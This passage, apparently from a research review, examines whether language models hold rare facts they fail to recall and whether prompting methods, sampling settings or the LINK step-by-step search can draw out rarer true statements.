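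One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly after a long stretch of filler, but not after a single filler sentence.

**Related facts.** Gekhman and colleagues found that filler never matched ordinary thinking over many samples, so the content of the thinking must matter too. They extracted the facts the model had stated while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. Over many samples, this short list restored most of the benefit of thinking and clearly outperformed filler of the same length. It still outperformed filler after they removed every fact that mentioned the answer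 at all.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Given a list of the first nine kings, it also answered correctly with thinking off, but given filler of equal length, it named the seventh king. The earlier names seem to help in the same way as the opening of a Wikipedia article in the encoding test, except that with thinking on, the model generates this context itself.

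This also means the context can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the intermediate facts in 100 samples per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of the samples whose intermediate facts were all true and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared samples of the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy on samples with a false fact against its accuracy on samples without one, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope below 1 suggests that false facts reduce accuracy somewhat, at least on questions the model often gets right. However, noise in the accuracy estimates also lowers the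 slope, and some estimates rest on as few as ten samples, so the true effect within a question may be smaller.

Keeping only samples whose stated facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The facts were checked with a search engine, so these gains estimate what a better choice of samples could achieve, not what the model can do from parametric knowledge alone.

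### Right answers that a model does not give

An earlier study looked for unexpressed knowledge inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate and calculated

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

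They compared several ways of scoring answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's intermediate calculations. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to differ greatly between models of similar size.

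One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with the same code as a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The study illustrates the scoring with six candidate answers, which form eight correct–wrong pairs. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first.

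This example fits "knowledge overshadowing", an explanation that *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites from earlier research, in which common facts suppress the recall of related rare ones. Far more has presumably been written about the BMW engine than about the bus. Similarly, the better-known novel called *Choke* displaced the one GPT-4 was asked about.

In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The share was 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a generation probability below 1%. Repeated sampling therefore cannot recover everything a model holds. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

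However, ranking an answer first is easier than producing it, because the probe only has to score the correct name above the wrong ones the model generated. In the 9% of cases, the correct answer is also the only candidate the researchers inserted by hand, so it might differ from the others in ways unrelated to truth. The three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

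WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions raise a similar issue. Without options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form. With options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But the options let a model avoid the difficult direction. Given "Love and Money" as an option, it can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction it learned from the article.

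Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, make a much larger claim about hidden knowledge on weaker evidence. A model asked for the capital of Washington state may say "Seattle" while still giving "Olympia" a high probability. To measure such cases, they define Hits@k as the share of questions for which one of the k most probable tokens matches the correct answer. For Llama 3 8B on the DBpedia questions from *Head-to-Tail*, the results were as follows.

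| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 36.9% |
| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 87.1% |

Hits@100, in the last row, is not a credible measure of stored facts, although it seems to show that the model holds nearly all of them, whether common or rare. A token counts as a match if it shares just three consecutive characters with the answer, so "son" would match "Anderson", and among 100 tokens such matches must often happen by chance. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, scored 70.8% on the tail, above the 64.6% for Llama 2 70B, even though its accuracy was only 0.6% and the larger model's was 8.1%.

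In a second, more informative experiment, Tao and colleagues blocked the reply "unsure", which their prompt had allowed, and made the models continue from the next most probable informative token. On the DBpedia tail, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 6.0% to 12.7% for Llama 3 70B. On the tail of the film questions, no model gained more than 2 points. Models therefore sometimes answer "unsure" when they could have answered correctly, but far less often than Hits@100 implies.

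### Facts that are far more obscure

Most of WikiProfile's facts are not very obscure. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to hold so they could measure encoding even in small models. Their rare facts come from the least-viewed fifth of the sampled articles, but each appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and developers often repeat Wikipedia in training. The 94.5% encoding rate therefore applies to facts from little-read Wikipedia articles, not to the long tail as a whole.

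On the most obscure tier of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by contrast, even the best models answer only about a quarter of the questions correctly, partly by guessing. (An early version of the paper reported scores near zero for every model because it deducted points for wrong answers.) The questions come without surrounding text, so we can't tell from the scores whether the facts are missing or out of reach.

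If the models held these facts but could not recall them, thinking should recover many of them, as it does on WikiProfile. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking improved overall accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth of the seven tiers and disappeared in the seventh. This suggests that most facts in the seventh tier are missing from the weights, although thinking also made some models refuse more often, which could hide a small benefit.

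Models differ in how rare a fact must be before they lack it. On the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it. Unless thinking mainly made it more willing to answer, the model holds many facts from that tier that it does not recall without thinking. Smaller models start to lack facts at much lower levels of rarity. Gemma 3 1B lacks most of the facts in WikiProfile, while the largest models encode almost all of them.

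Ma and Hewitt's attempt to improve recall by training fits this account. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering TriviaQA questions correctly after thinking, and its accuracy on unseen TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA Verified comes, its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Better use of parametric knowledge can't help much if a model of this size never stored most of the answers. What the model learned from trivia questions may also not transfer well to SimpleQA.

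Pan and colleagues attribute the many partial replies on ElephantBench to incomplete recall, but their test does not restore the original context, so some of the omitted answers may be missing from the model rather than out of reach.

A more direct test would apply WikiProfile's method to the obscure tiers. For the founding year of a small town, the prompt would be the history section of the town's article, cut off just before the year. Control models trained without the article would show how often the context alone is enough to guess the year. If models trained on the article did no better than the controls, the fact would be missing for practical purposes.

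The results so far suggest that a model's recall of facts it holds depends heavily on how much context the prompt gives. The opening of an article gives the most context, while a direct question gives less but still names the subject. An open-ended request for rare facts doesn't name a subject, so a model may pass the encoding test for a fact and still never mention it.

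## Does a model give rarer facts when told to?

In the two most direct tests, asking a model for less common facts had little or no effect on how common its facts were. One test used ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, and the other used GPT-5. Newer prompting methods make a model's answers more varied, but tests of these methods did not measure whether the additional answers were rare.

### The 2023 experiment

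Li and colleagues tested instruction-only prompting, which means asking for uncommon facts in words, without a search procedure. They turned each of 200 rules, such as the one about allergies, ingredients and dishes, into a sentence with blanks. The prompt named the kind of term each blank needed and asked for 50 sets of terms. The rare version added "Use less frequent terms of A and B and C". ChatGPT and GPT-4 each produced 200 statements per rule with the ordinary prompt and 200 with the rare version.

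Li and colleagues then used InstructGPT's likelihoods to compute the head–tail gap, δ, for every rule. If the instruction had worked, δ would have been clearly positive, above about 0.3 by their rule of thumb. The average was −0.14 for ChatGPT and −0.02 for GPT-4. ChatGPT's "less frequent" statements were therefore slightly more likely than its ordinary ones, and GPT-4's two lists were about equally likely. Most individual rules also had a δ close to zero, so the low averages were not caused by large effects cancelling out.

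Two lists with a δ of zero may still contain different terms. GPT-4 could have replaced every dish on the first list with an equally familiar one. It could also have added a few rare dishes, but many would have raised δ unless the other dishes became more common. If a tenth of the statements had scored 1 point lower and the rest had stayed the same, δ would have been +0.1.

False statements could distort the comparison, since being false also lowers a statement's likelihood. But for one rule, Li and colleagues plotted only the statements that human judges had marked as correct, and GPT-4's two lists still covered the same range of likelihoods.

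The design may hide a small effect. An ordinary list of 200 combinations probably already extends beyond the most familiar dishes, so asking for rarer ones can make less difference. Someone who asked for five facts and then for five uncommon ones might see a larger change. If the scores are averages per token, they may also understate how rare a long, obscure name is, as in the Tarapacá example. But the guided search that Li and colleagues propose as an alternative had an average δ of +0.48 on the same scores, so the measure can detect rarer terms when a method finds enough of them.

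Many of the statements were also wrong. Judges found that 78% of GPT-4's supposedly rare statements and 56% of ChatGPT's had the right kinds of terms and a valid conclusion. By Li and colleagues' own measure, the supposedly rare statements were no less likely than the ordinary ones, which weakens their explanation that errors are expected among low-likelihood statements.

### Ten ways of asking

Li and colleagues tried ten versions of the instruction on GPT-4 to see whether the wording mattered. Nine combined "terms", "words" or "entities" with "less frequent", "less common" or "lower frequency", and the tenth used "terms" with a lower probability in a language model's distribution. For some rules δ varied between wordings, but no wording was consistently better than the rest, and the guided search did better than all ten.

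The ten versions of the prompt are near-synonyms, so the result shows that rephrasing does not help, but other kinds of prompt might. None of the ten gives an example of a rare term, sets a threshold for rarity such as fewer than 100 page views a month, rules out the obvious answers, or asks the model to consider which terms are common before it replies.

### Sorting the output afterwards

GPT-4 might still produce some rare statements among the common ones. To find them, Li and colleagues sorted its statements by likelihood under InstructGPT, taking the lowest 75% as the rare set and the highest 75% as the common set. The two sets still overlapped heavily, and the researchers concluded that filtering a finished list does not work.

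This test could not have shown much separation. In a list of 200, each set contains 150 statements, and the middle 100 statements belong to both. Two thirds of each set is therefore the same. If q₁ is the mean score of the least likely quarter of the list and q₄ that of the most likely quarter, the shared statements cancel out:

δ = (q₄ − q₁) / 3

The table gives the expected δ for scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The last column assumes σ = 0.3, an invented value.

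| Share taken from each end | Overlap, as a share of each set | δ | δ if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 0.85σ | 0.25 |
| 50% | none | 1.60σ | 0.48 |
| 25% | none | 2.54σ | 0.76 |
| 10% | none | 3.51σ | 1.05 |

With these numbers, the 75% test would miss the 0.3 mark, but cutting the same list in half would match the guided search's average. The results would be much the same if Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4's ordinary and "less frequent" lists separately, because the two lists had almost the same distribution.

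A large δ from sorting would not prove much either, because splitting any list by score gives a positive δ, even if the list contains only famous dishes. False or clumsy statements also get the lowest scores. A better test would be to keep a small share of the list, compare it with an outside measure of rarity such as a corpus count, and have people check whether the statements are true.

### Questions written to order

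*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides a newer test, because GPT-5 wrote some of its questions. The prompt specified a difficulty tier, gave sample questions and answers, and changed the region and subject from batch to batch for variety. About 82% of GPT-5's questions landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt requested. Of the 401 in the final set, 166 were in tier 1, 152 in tier 2, 51 in tier 3, 32 in tier 4 and none in the three hardest tiers.

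The two easiest tiers contain the questions that a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters can answer. Unlike a likelihood score, a measure based on which models can answer depends little on the length or style of the sentence. But a question about an obscure hill counts as easy if a small model can guess the country. Since the two studies measure rarity so differently, a flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain both results.

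The 82% figure probably overstates the failure. The paper used GPT-5 mainly to fill tiers 1 and 2, and asked it for harder questions only as a supplement. The figure combines all these requests, so it does not show how often GPT-5 wrote an easy question when asked for a hard one. The prompt also required short, verifiable answers, which may have favoured well-documented facts.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* explains the result by arguing that a model cannot reliably write questions beyond its own knowledge. But GPT-5 correctly answers 43.9% of the tier 6 questions, so it holds many facts far more obscure than those it wrote questions about. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them less often.

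Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the δ experiment on a 2026 model. The most recent model in these direct tests is GPT-5, released in 2025.

### Why asking has so little effect

Li and colleagues blame training models to predict the most likely next token. Strictly speaking, this training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so it should still state rare facts, though rarely. Asking for uncommon facts may also produce common ones, because web pages that list "little-known facts" often copy each other. The most likely reply may be a fact that thousands of pages describe as little known.

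Later training can strengthen the preference for common answers. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind of reply they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They model the reward for a reply y to a prompt x, leaving aside random noise, as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

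Here r_true is the real quality of the reply and π_ref is the probability that a base model assigns to it. If α is positive, people favour typical text over equally good but less typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The more probable replies got higher ratings for helpfulness, with an α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

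During training, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. Among equally good replies, the best solution is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model gives four equally good answers with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. If γ is 2, the trained model gives them with probabilities of about 79%, 20%, 2% and 0.02%. The rarest answer falls from one reply in 100 to about one in 4,600.

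The calculation applies only to equally good replies. If a user asks for rare facts, a reply that gives one is better and should receive a higher reward. But annotators may not know which facts are rare, and may suspect that an unfamiliar claim is false.

Models can lose variety even without annotators' preferences, so those preferences cannot be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a test in which models were given a set of options and told how often to choose each one. The table shows the average error over five such tasks. An error of 0 means the model's choices matched the requested frequencies, and 1 means the two did not overlap at all.

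| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The Mistral model lost variety even though, according to its public description, it was trained on sample replies and not on human preferences. OLMo-2 has a public version from each training stage, and its error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on sample replies, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. More training on ordinary text does not seem to have this effect, since a Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mainly for coding, had an error of 0.17.

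However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on sample replies can make output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's text from the model's in a conversation also affect variety, narrowing the range of replies.

The loss of variety can be extreme. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o completed a sentence about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. It gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is about 50%. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. An instruction to avoid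 common facts might likewise move a model from its most likely answer to its second most likely.

This loss of variety is probably only part of the reason for the near-zero δ. Jang and colleagues took one answer per call, whereas Li and colleagues asked for 50 sets of terms in one reply, which forces some variety. Their guided search also got its rare terms from InstructGPT, itself a tuned model, so tuning had not stopped it from producing them. Models can favour familiar names even when the names are supplied. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to pick popular wrong answers over less well-known correct ones in multiple-choice questions.

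### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how evenly the software picks among possible tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 therefore gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the log-probabilities of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as probable as the second. At temperature 2, the highest setting available, it would still be about 1,100 times as probable. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, where almost any token could appear and the output would be gibberish. Yun and colleagues also report that the narrowing persists at high temperatures.

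Smaller increases in temperature may be harmless, but they have limited benefits. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature in their guided search from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of correct statements fell only from 82.9% to 81.0%. The statements meant to be rare had low likelihoods at every setting, except those for one of the six rules at 0.5. A separate ranking step was already selecting unlikely terms, so these tests do not show whether raising the temperature would help with a plain request.

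### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method that asks for several replies at once, each with a probability. The prompt can also limit the request to replies from the tails of the distribution, for example those with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke about coffee gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives the most typical distribution, which includes less typical jokes.

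In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting did, measured by the average difference in meaning between replies. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems by the open model Tulu at several stages of training. After preference training, Tulu's poems kept 24% of the base model's variety with direct prompting and 67% with Verbalized Sampling.

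The test of Verbalized Sampling closest to factual recall uses 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. In 100 answers per question, Verbalized Sampling produced more distinct correct answers than direct prompting, and nearly all its answers were right. It also brought each answer's frequency closer to its frequency in RedPajama, a large collection of training text.

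These results do not show that the method can retrieve rare facts, because every US state is famous and the questions are designed to require no specialist knowledge. Matching the frequencies in text is also the wrong target for someone who wants rare facts, since a model that matched them perfectly would still seldom state one.

Asking for low-probability answers might work better. Zhang and colleagues found that variety increased as they lowered the probability limit in the prompt, but they measured how much the replies differed, not how rare they were. The model writes the probabilities itself, so it can label a familiar answer as unlikely. A limit of 0.10 also excludes few answers when dozens are possible.

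In *Synonymix* (2026), asking a model for unlikely stories did not remove the familiar elements. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b to write life stories for invented people. The facts differed, but fluorescent lamps and kitchen floors kept appearing. When the researchers used Verbalized Sampling to request low-probability stories, these still had similar stylistic features.

For lists, simply asking for all the answers may work just as well as Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two. The table shows the percentage of possible answers covered on a set of simple questions.

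| Model and prompt | 20 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for all answers | 67.2 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling | 56.1 | 77.6 | 92.0 |
| Llama 8B, asked for all answers | 66.7 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| Llama 8B, Verbalized Sampling | 60.3 | 89.3 | 95.0 |

The position of the instructions seems to explain much of the difference for GPT-4o. Verbalized Sampling puts them in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. When the plain request was put there too, GPT-4o covered 76.3% in 100 answers, about the same as with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B covered 83.0%, so asking for probabilities did help it in that position.

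### Random words in the prompt

In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tried putting unrelated words in front of a question. They sent each of 100 requests, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times, which yields 1,000 names per request. The table shows the median number of different answers.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a random word | With a random sentence |
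|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |

The random text nearly doubled the number of answers from Gemma, the smallest model, but added only one or two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Up to ten random words worked no better than one. For Gemma, meaningless strings of letters gave the same results as real words, so the method seems to work by disturbing the prompt rather than by suggesting new ideas.

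Agrawal and Goyal did not measure whether the additional answers were correct or obscure. In one of their examples, five random words come before a request for ten living indigenous languages. The reply includes Navajo, Cherokee, Quechua and Maya, which are among the best-known answers.

Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many valid replies to the same request, and DivPO, which favours good replies that are unusual among a set of candidates. Both require access to training. A reply that is unusual among a model's candidates also may not be rare in written text.

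### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues report a gap between what tuned models can describe and what they can do. Over five tasks with known target frequencies, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52 when it picked one option per call. Seven other prompts, including one with a step-by-step sampling procedure, reduced this to 0.43 at best. When GPT-4o instead listed representative outcomes or wrote out the probabilities in one reply, the error was 0.03.

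These tasks are weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the prompt states the target frequencies and the model only has to repeat them. A test on opinion surveys is more informative, because GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 questions with no figures in the prompt. Asking it to play 100 different people and counting the answers gave an error of 0.46, while asking once for the whole distribution gave 0.22.

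Two studies from autumn 2026 also found that simulated people give too narrow a range of answers. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, the simulated respondents never chose 85 of 206 survey options, including some that are common among real people. When the model stated probabilities instead of choosing, it gave every option a probability above zero. That comparison favours stated probabilities, because giving an option a small probability is easier than choosing it. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* found that no model it tested matched the range of real respondents' answers at any temperature or level of reasoning effort.

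One could apply the same idea to rare facts by having a model write a long list of candidates and using ordinary software to pick from it at random. But the model would still have to put the rare items on the list, because an open request for rare facts, unlike a survey question, doesn't supply the options.

### Variety, rarity and truth

Studies of prompting measure different combinations of variety and obscurity, which are separate qualities. A model that names each of the 50 US states equally often gives varied answers that are all well known, while one that always mentions the same Chilean village gives an obscure answer with no variety.

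| Study | Variety | Rarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not measured | Likelihood under InstructGPT | Human judges |
| Zhang and colleagues, list questions | Number of correct answers covered | Only the match with text frequencies | Share of answers that are correct |
| Agrawal and Goyal | Number of different answers | Not measured | Not measured |

A prompt that produces rarer facts may also produce more errors, so accuracy needs to be checked separately. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, models wrote longer texts about named entities, and the texts' accuracy correlated strongly with the entities' popularity. In Chinese, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were about twice as accurate on frequent entities as on rare ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

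An example with invented numbers shows how the measures can conflict. One prompt gets 100 different statements from a model, of which ten are rare and nine of those ten are true. A second prompt also gets 100 different statements, but 40 are rare and 16 of those 40 are true. The two prompts score the same on variety, and the second yields more rare truths. But 60% of the second prompt's rare statements are false, compared with 10% of the first's, so the second is useful only to someone who can check them.

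## Can a step-by-step search produce statements that are both rare and true?

A step-by-step search can produce mostly true statements to which a language model assigns a lower likelihood than ordinary ones. The method with the most detailed results is LINK (Logic-Induced-Knowledge-Search). Li and colleagues introduced it in *In Search of the Long-Tail* as an alternative to plain instructions, which had not made ChatGPT or GPT-4 give rarer terms. LINK prompts a model for one term of a statement at a time, removes wrong answers and keeps the least likely of the rest. It is less clear whether the resulting statements are rare in any sense beyond their low likelihood.

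### The rule

Every LINK statement starts from a symbolic rule, which is a logical pattern with variables in place of names. The code for *In Search of the Long-Tail* includes this one about food allergies:

allergic to(P, A) & ingredient in(Z, B) & one type of(Z, A) → not able to eat(P, B)

If a person P is allergic to a food allergen A, and a dish B contains an ingredient Z that is a type of A, then P cannot eat B. Each predicate in the conditions, such as "P is allergic to A", links two variables, and together the predicates form a chain from P to A to Z to B. The search can therefore fill each new variable using one it has already filled.

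Each rule must have at least three variables and require some inference, so "a person allergic to A reacts badly to A" does not qualify. Li and colleagues also left out predicates that models are unlikely to know, such as the height of a particular tree. Some rules give conditions that make something possible, for example that a person can grow a plant if it suits the local climate. Others give conditions that make something impossible, for example that a person cannot use a technology invented centuries later.

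According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote 14 general patterns and had GPT-4 make them more specific. For a pattern about minimum ages, GPT-4 suggested replacing "object" with vehicle, machinery, alcohol, firearm, tattoo equipment or tobacco product. The researchers discarded unsuitable suggestions by hand.

### Filling one variable at a time

In the allergy rule, P is always "Person X", so the search begins with the allergen. The prompt for each later variable contains only the predicates that link it to variables already filled. For example, once the search has filled in butter, it prompts the model for 50 dishes that complete "ingredient_in(butter, B)". One possible answer is saag chicken, an Indian dish with leafy greens.

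The software makes up to four such calls for each partly filled statement, for a maximum of 200 values. Between calls, it instructs the model not to repeat accepted values and sets a penalty meant to block rejected ones. It abandons a partial statement if two calls in a row yield no acceptable values. Li and colleagues used InstructGPT to generate the values.

Some rules involve facts with a single correct answer, such as a year or a minimum age. For these, the search runs backwards from the conclusion. Li and colleagues found that this gave better statements, presumably because a model can more easily give the year a particular product was invented than name a product invented in a particular year.

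LINK thus turns open generation into a series of questions that are closer to recall. With an open request for unusual allergy facts, a model has to come up with the dish unaided, whereas LINK supplies an ingredient and prompts the model to list dishes that contain it. Requesting 200 dishes also forces the model beyond the obvious ones.

### Checking each value

A second model, the critic, checks every value. Li and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model trained to follow instructions. It judges whether the value is the right type of thing ("Saag chicken is a name of a dish or food") and whether the predicate is true ("Butter is an ingredient in saag chicken"). LINK uses the critic's probability of answering "yes" instead of the answer itself, because Li and colleagues had noticed that the critic often rejected true statements but gave them a higher probability of "yes" than false ones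 from the same predicate.

LINK accepts a value only if its "yes" probability is above a threshold, which starts at 0.85. If no value passes, LINK lowers the threshold by 0.05. If it later finds values that score higher than the current threshold, it raises the threshold by 0.05 and removes earlier values that no longer pass. Suppose the best dish in one batch scores 0.78. LINK lowers the threshold to 0.75 and accepts the dish. If the next batch contains a dish that scores 0.82, LINK raises the threshold to 0.80 and removes the earlier dish.

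This procedure compares values with each other, not with a fixed standard of truth. Li and colleagues set a minimum threshold for types (0.65) but describe none for facts, so if every proposed value is false, the threshold may fall far enough for one to pass. This may explain one of the errors that human judges caught, a statement that a person in Houston cannot eat chocolate. The statement came from a rule about places that ban certain foods, and the search may have found no true example for Houston.

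The moving threshold can also remove rare but true statements. The critic probably assigns higher confidence to familiar dishes, and each high-confidence "yes" can raise the threshold for obscure ones.

### Keeping the least likely

A third model, the original Llama with 7 billion parameters, scores the remaining candidates by likelihood. The software first writes the predicates filled so far as ordinary sentences and joins them with "and". For the rare set, it keeps the least likely 75%, or the least likely 200 if there are more than 200 candidates. For the common set, it reverses the ranking. The software filters after every variable, so the next prompt builds only on the terms it kept.

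The table follows two possible paths through the allergy rule. The numbers are invented and show how much each term adds to the total log-likelihood. Bagna càuda is an anchovy dip from northern Italy.

| Variable | Common path | Rare path | Gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergen | dairy (−3.0) | fish (−4.0) | 1.0 |
| Ingredient | milk (−2.0) | anchovy (−4.5) | 3.5 |
| Dish | ice cream (−2.5) | bagna càuda (−6.5) | 7.5 |

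The finished statement includes only the predicates that mention the person: "If Person X is allergic to fish, Person X is not able to eat bagna càuda." It leaves out the anchovy, so about 5 of the 7.5 points remain. The anchovy still matters because it led the search to an unusual dish.

Small cuts at each step can add up to a large shift in likelihood. Suppose three terms contribute independently to the log-likelihood, each with standard deviation σ, and each cut ranks candidates by the newest term alone. Keeping the lowest 75% for one set and the highest 75% for the other separates the two sets by 0.85σ per step, or 2.5σ after three steps. A single 75% cut of the finished statements would separate them by only 1.5σ. These figures are only a rough guide because LINK ranks candidates by the entire partial statement.

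In practice, LINK can discard a much larger share of candidates. The published data set contains about 130 rare statements per rule, which suggests that the limit of 200 applies to a rule's whole list, not to each partial statement. If 100 partial statements each had 50 acceptable dishes, LINK would keep 200 of the 5,000 candidates, or 4%.

### Results

LINK's head–tail gap δ averaged 0.48 over 200 rules and was positive for most of them. With plain instructions, the average gap was roughly zero or slightly below.

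This figure probably overstates how rare the rare set is. LINK's common set appears to come from the same search, steered towards high likelihood, whereas the common sets for ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from ordinary prompts. If LINK shifted both of its sets equally far from an unselected set, the rare one would be only 0.24 below it, less than the 0.3 that Li and colleagues consider a decent separation. But their plot for one rule shows LINK's rare statements well below GPT-4's, so an unusually common comparison set does not explain the whole gap.

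Each statement went to three crowd workers, who judged by majority vote whether its terms had the right types and whether its conclusion followed. They checked 4,000 LINK statements, 1,975 of them from the rare set. The table gives the percentage judged correct.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right types | 85.40 | 91.80 | 94.23 |
| Valid conclusion | 67.50 | 84.82 | 88.71 |
| Both | 56.44 | 78.23 | 83.95 |

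LINK scores 5.7 points higher than GPT-4 overall, even though it uses an older generator. The judges agreed much less about ChatGPT's conclusions than about LINK's, so ChatGPT's score is the least certain.

LINK's accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Of its rare statements about natural properties, such as whether an object fits in a bag, 94% passed both checks, compared with 71% of those about locations. Some statements that failed were true. One said that a car cannot be placed in a drawer that has trouble containing a scroll saw. The judges accepted the conclusion, but the statement failed because the rule required a tool and a car is not one.

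### What happens without the critic or the re-ranking

To see what each part of LINK contributed, Li and colleagues removed parts of it and tested the results on a small sample of rules, with both InstructGPT and GPT-4 as the generator. The table shows the percentage of statements that passed both checks.

| Version of LINK | InstructGPT, rare | InstructGPT, common | GPT-4, rare | GPT-4, common |
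|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.33 | 93.00 | 89.25 | 90.83 |
| No critic | 33.00 | 59.75 | 40.00 | 72.08 |
| No critic or re-ranking | 58.25 | 59.33 | 74.50 | 75.58 |

Without the critic, two thirds of InstructGPT's rare statements were wrong. Much of this error came from the re-ranking, which selected for low likelihood and so favoured false statements. When the software picked values at random instead, accuracy was 58% (last row).

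We can estimate the size of this effect by treating the whole search as a single selection. There were 1.4 correct statements for every wrong one before re-ranking and 0.49 afterwards, so a wrong statement was about 2.8 times as likely as a correct one to end up in the rare set. For GPT-4, it was about 4.4 times as likely.

This would be expected if likelihood partly reflects plausibility. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues) gives the example that an actor is more likely to win an award than a battle. A search for unlikely sentences will find many implausible ones unless something filters them out.

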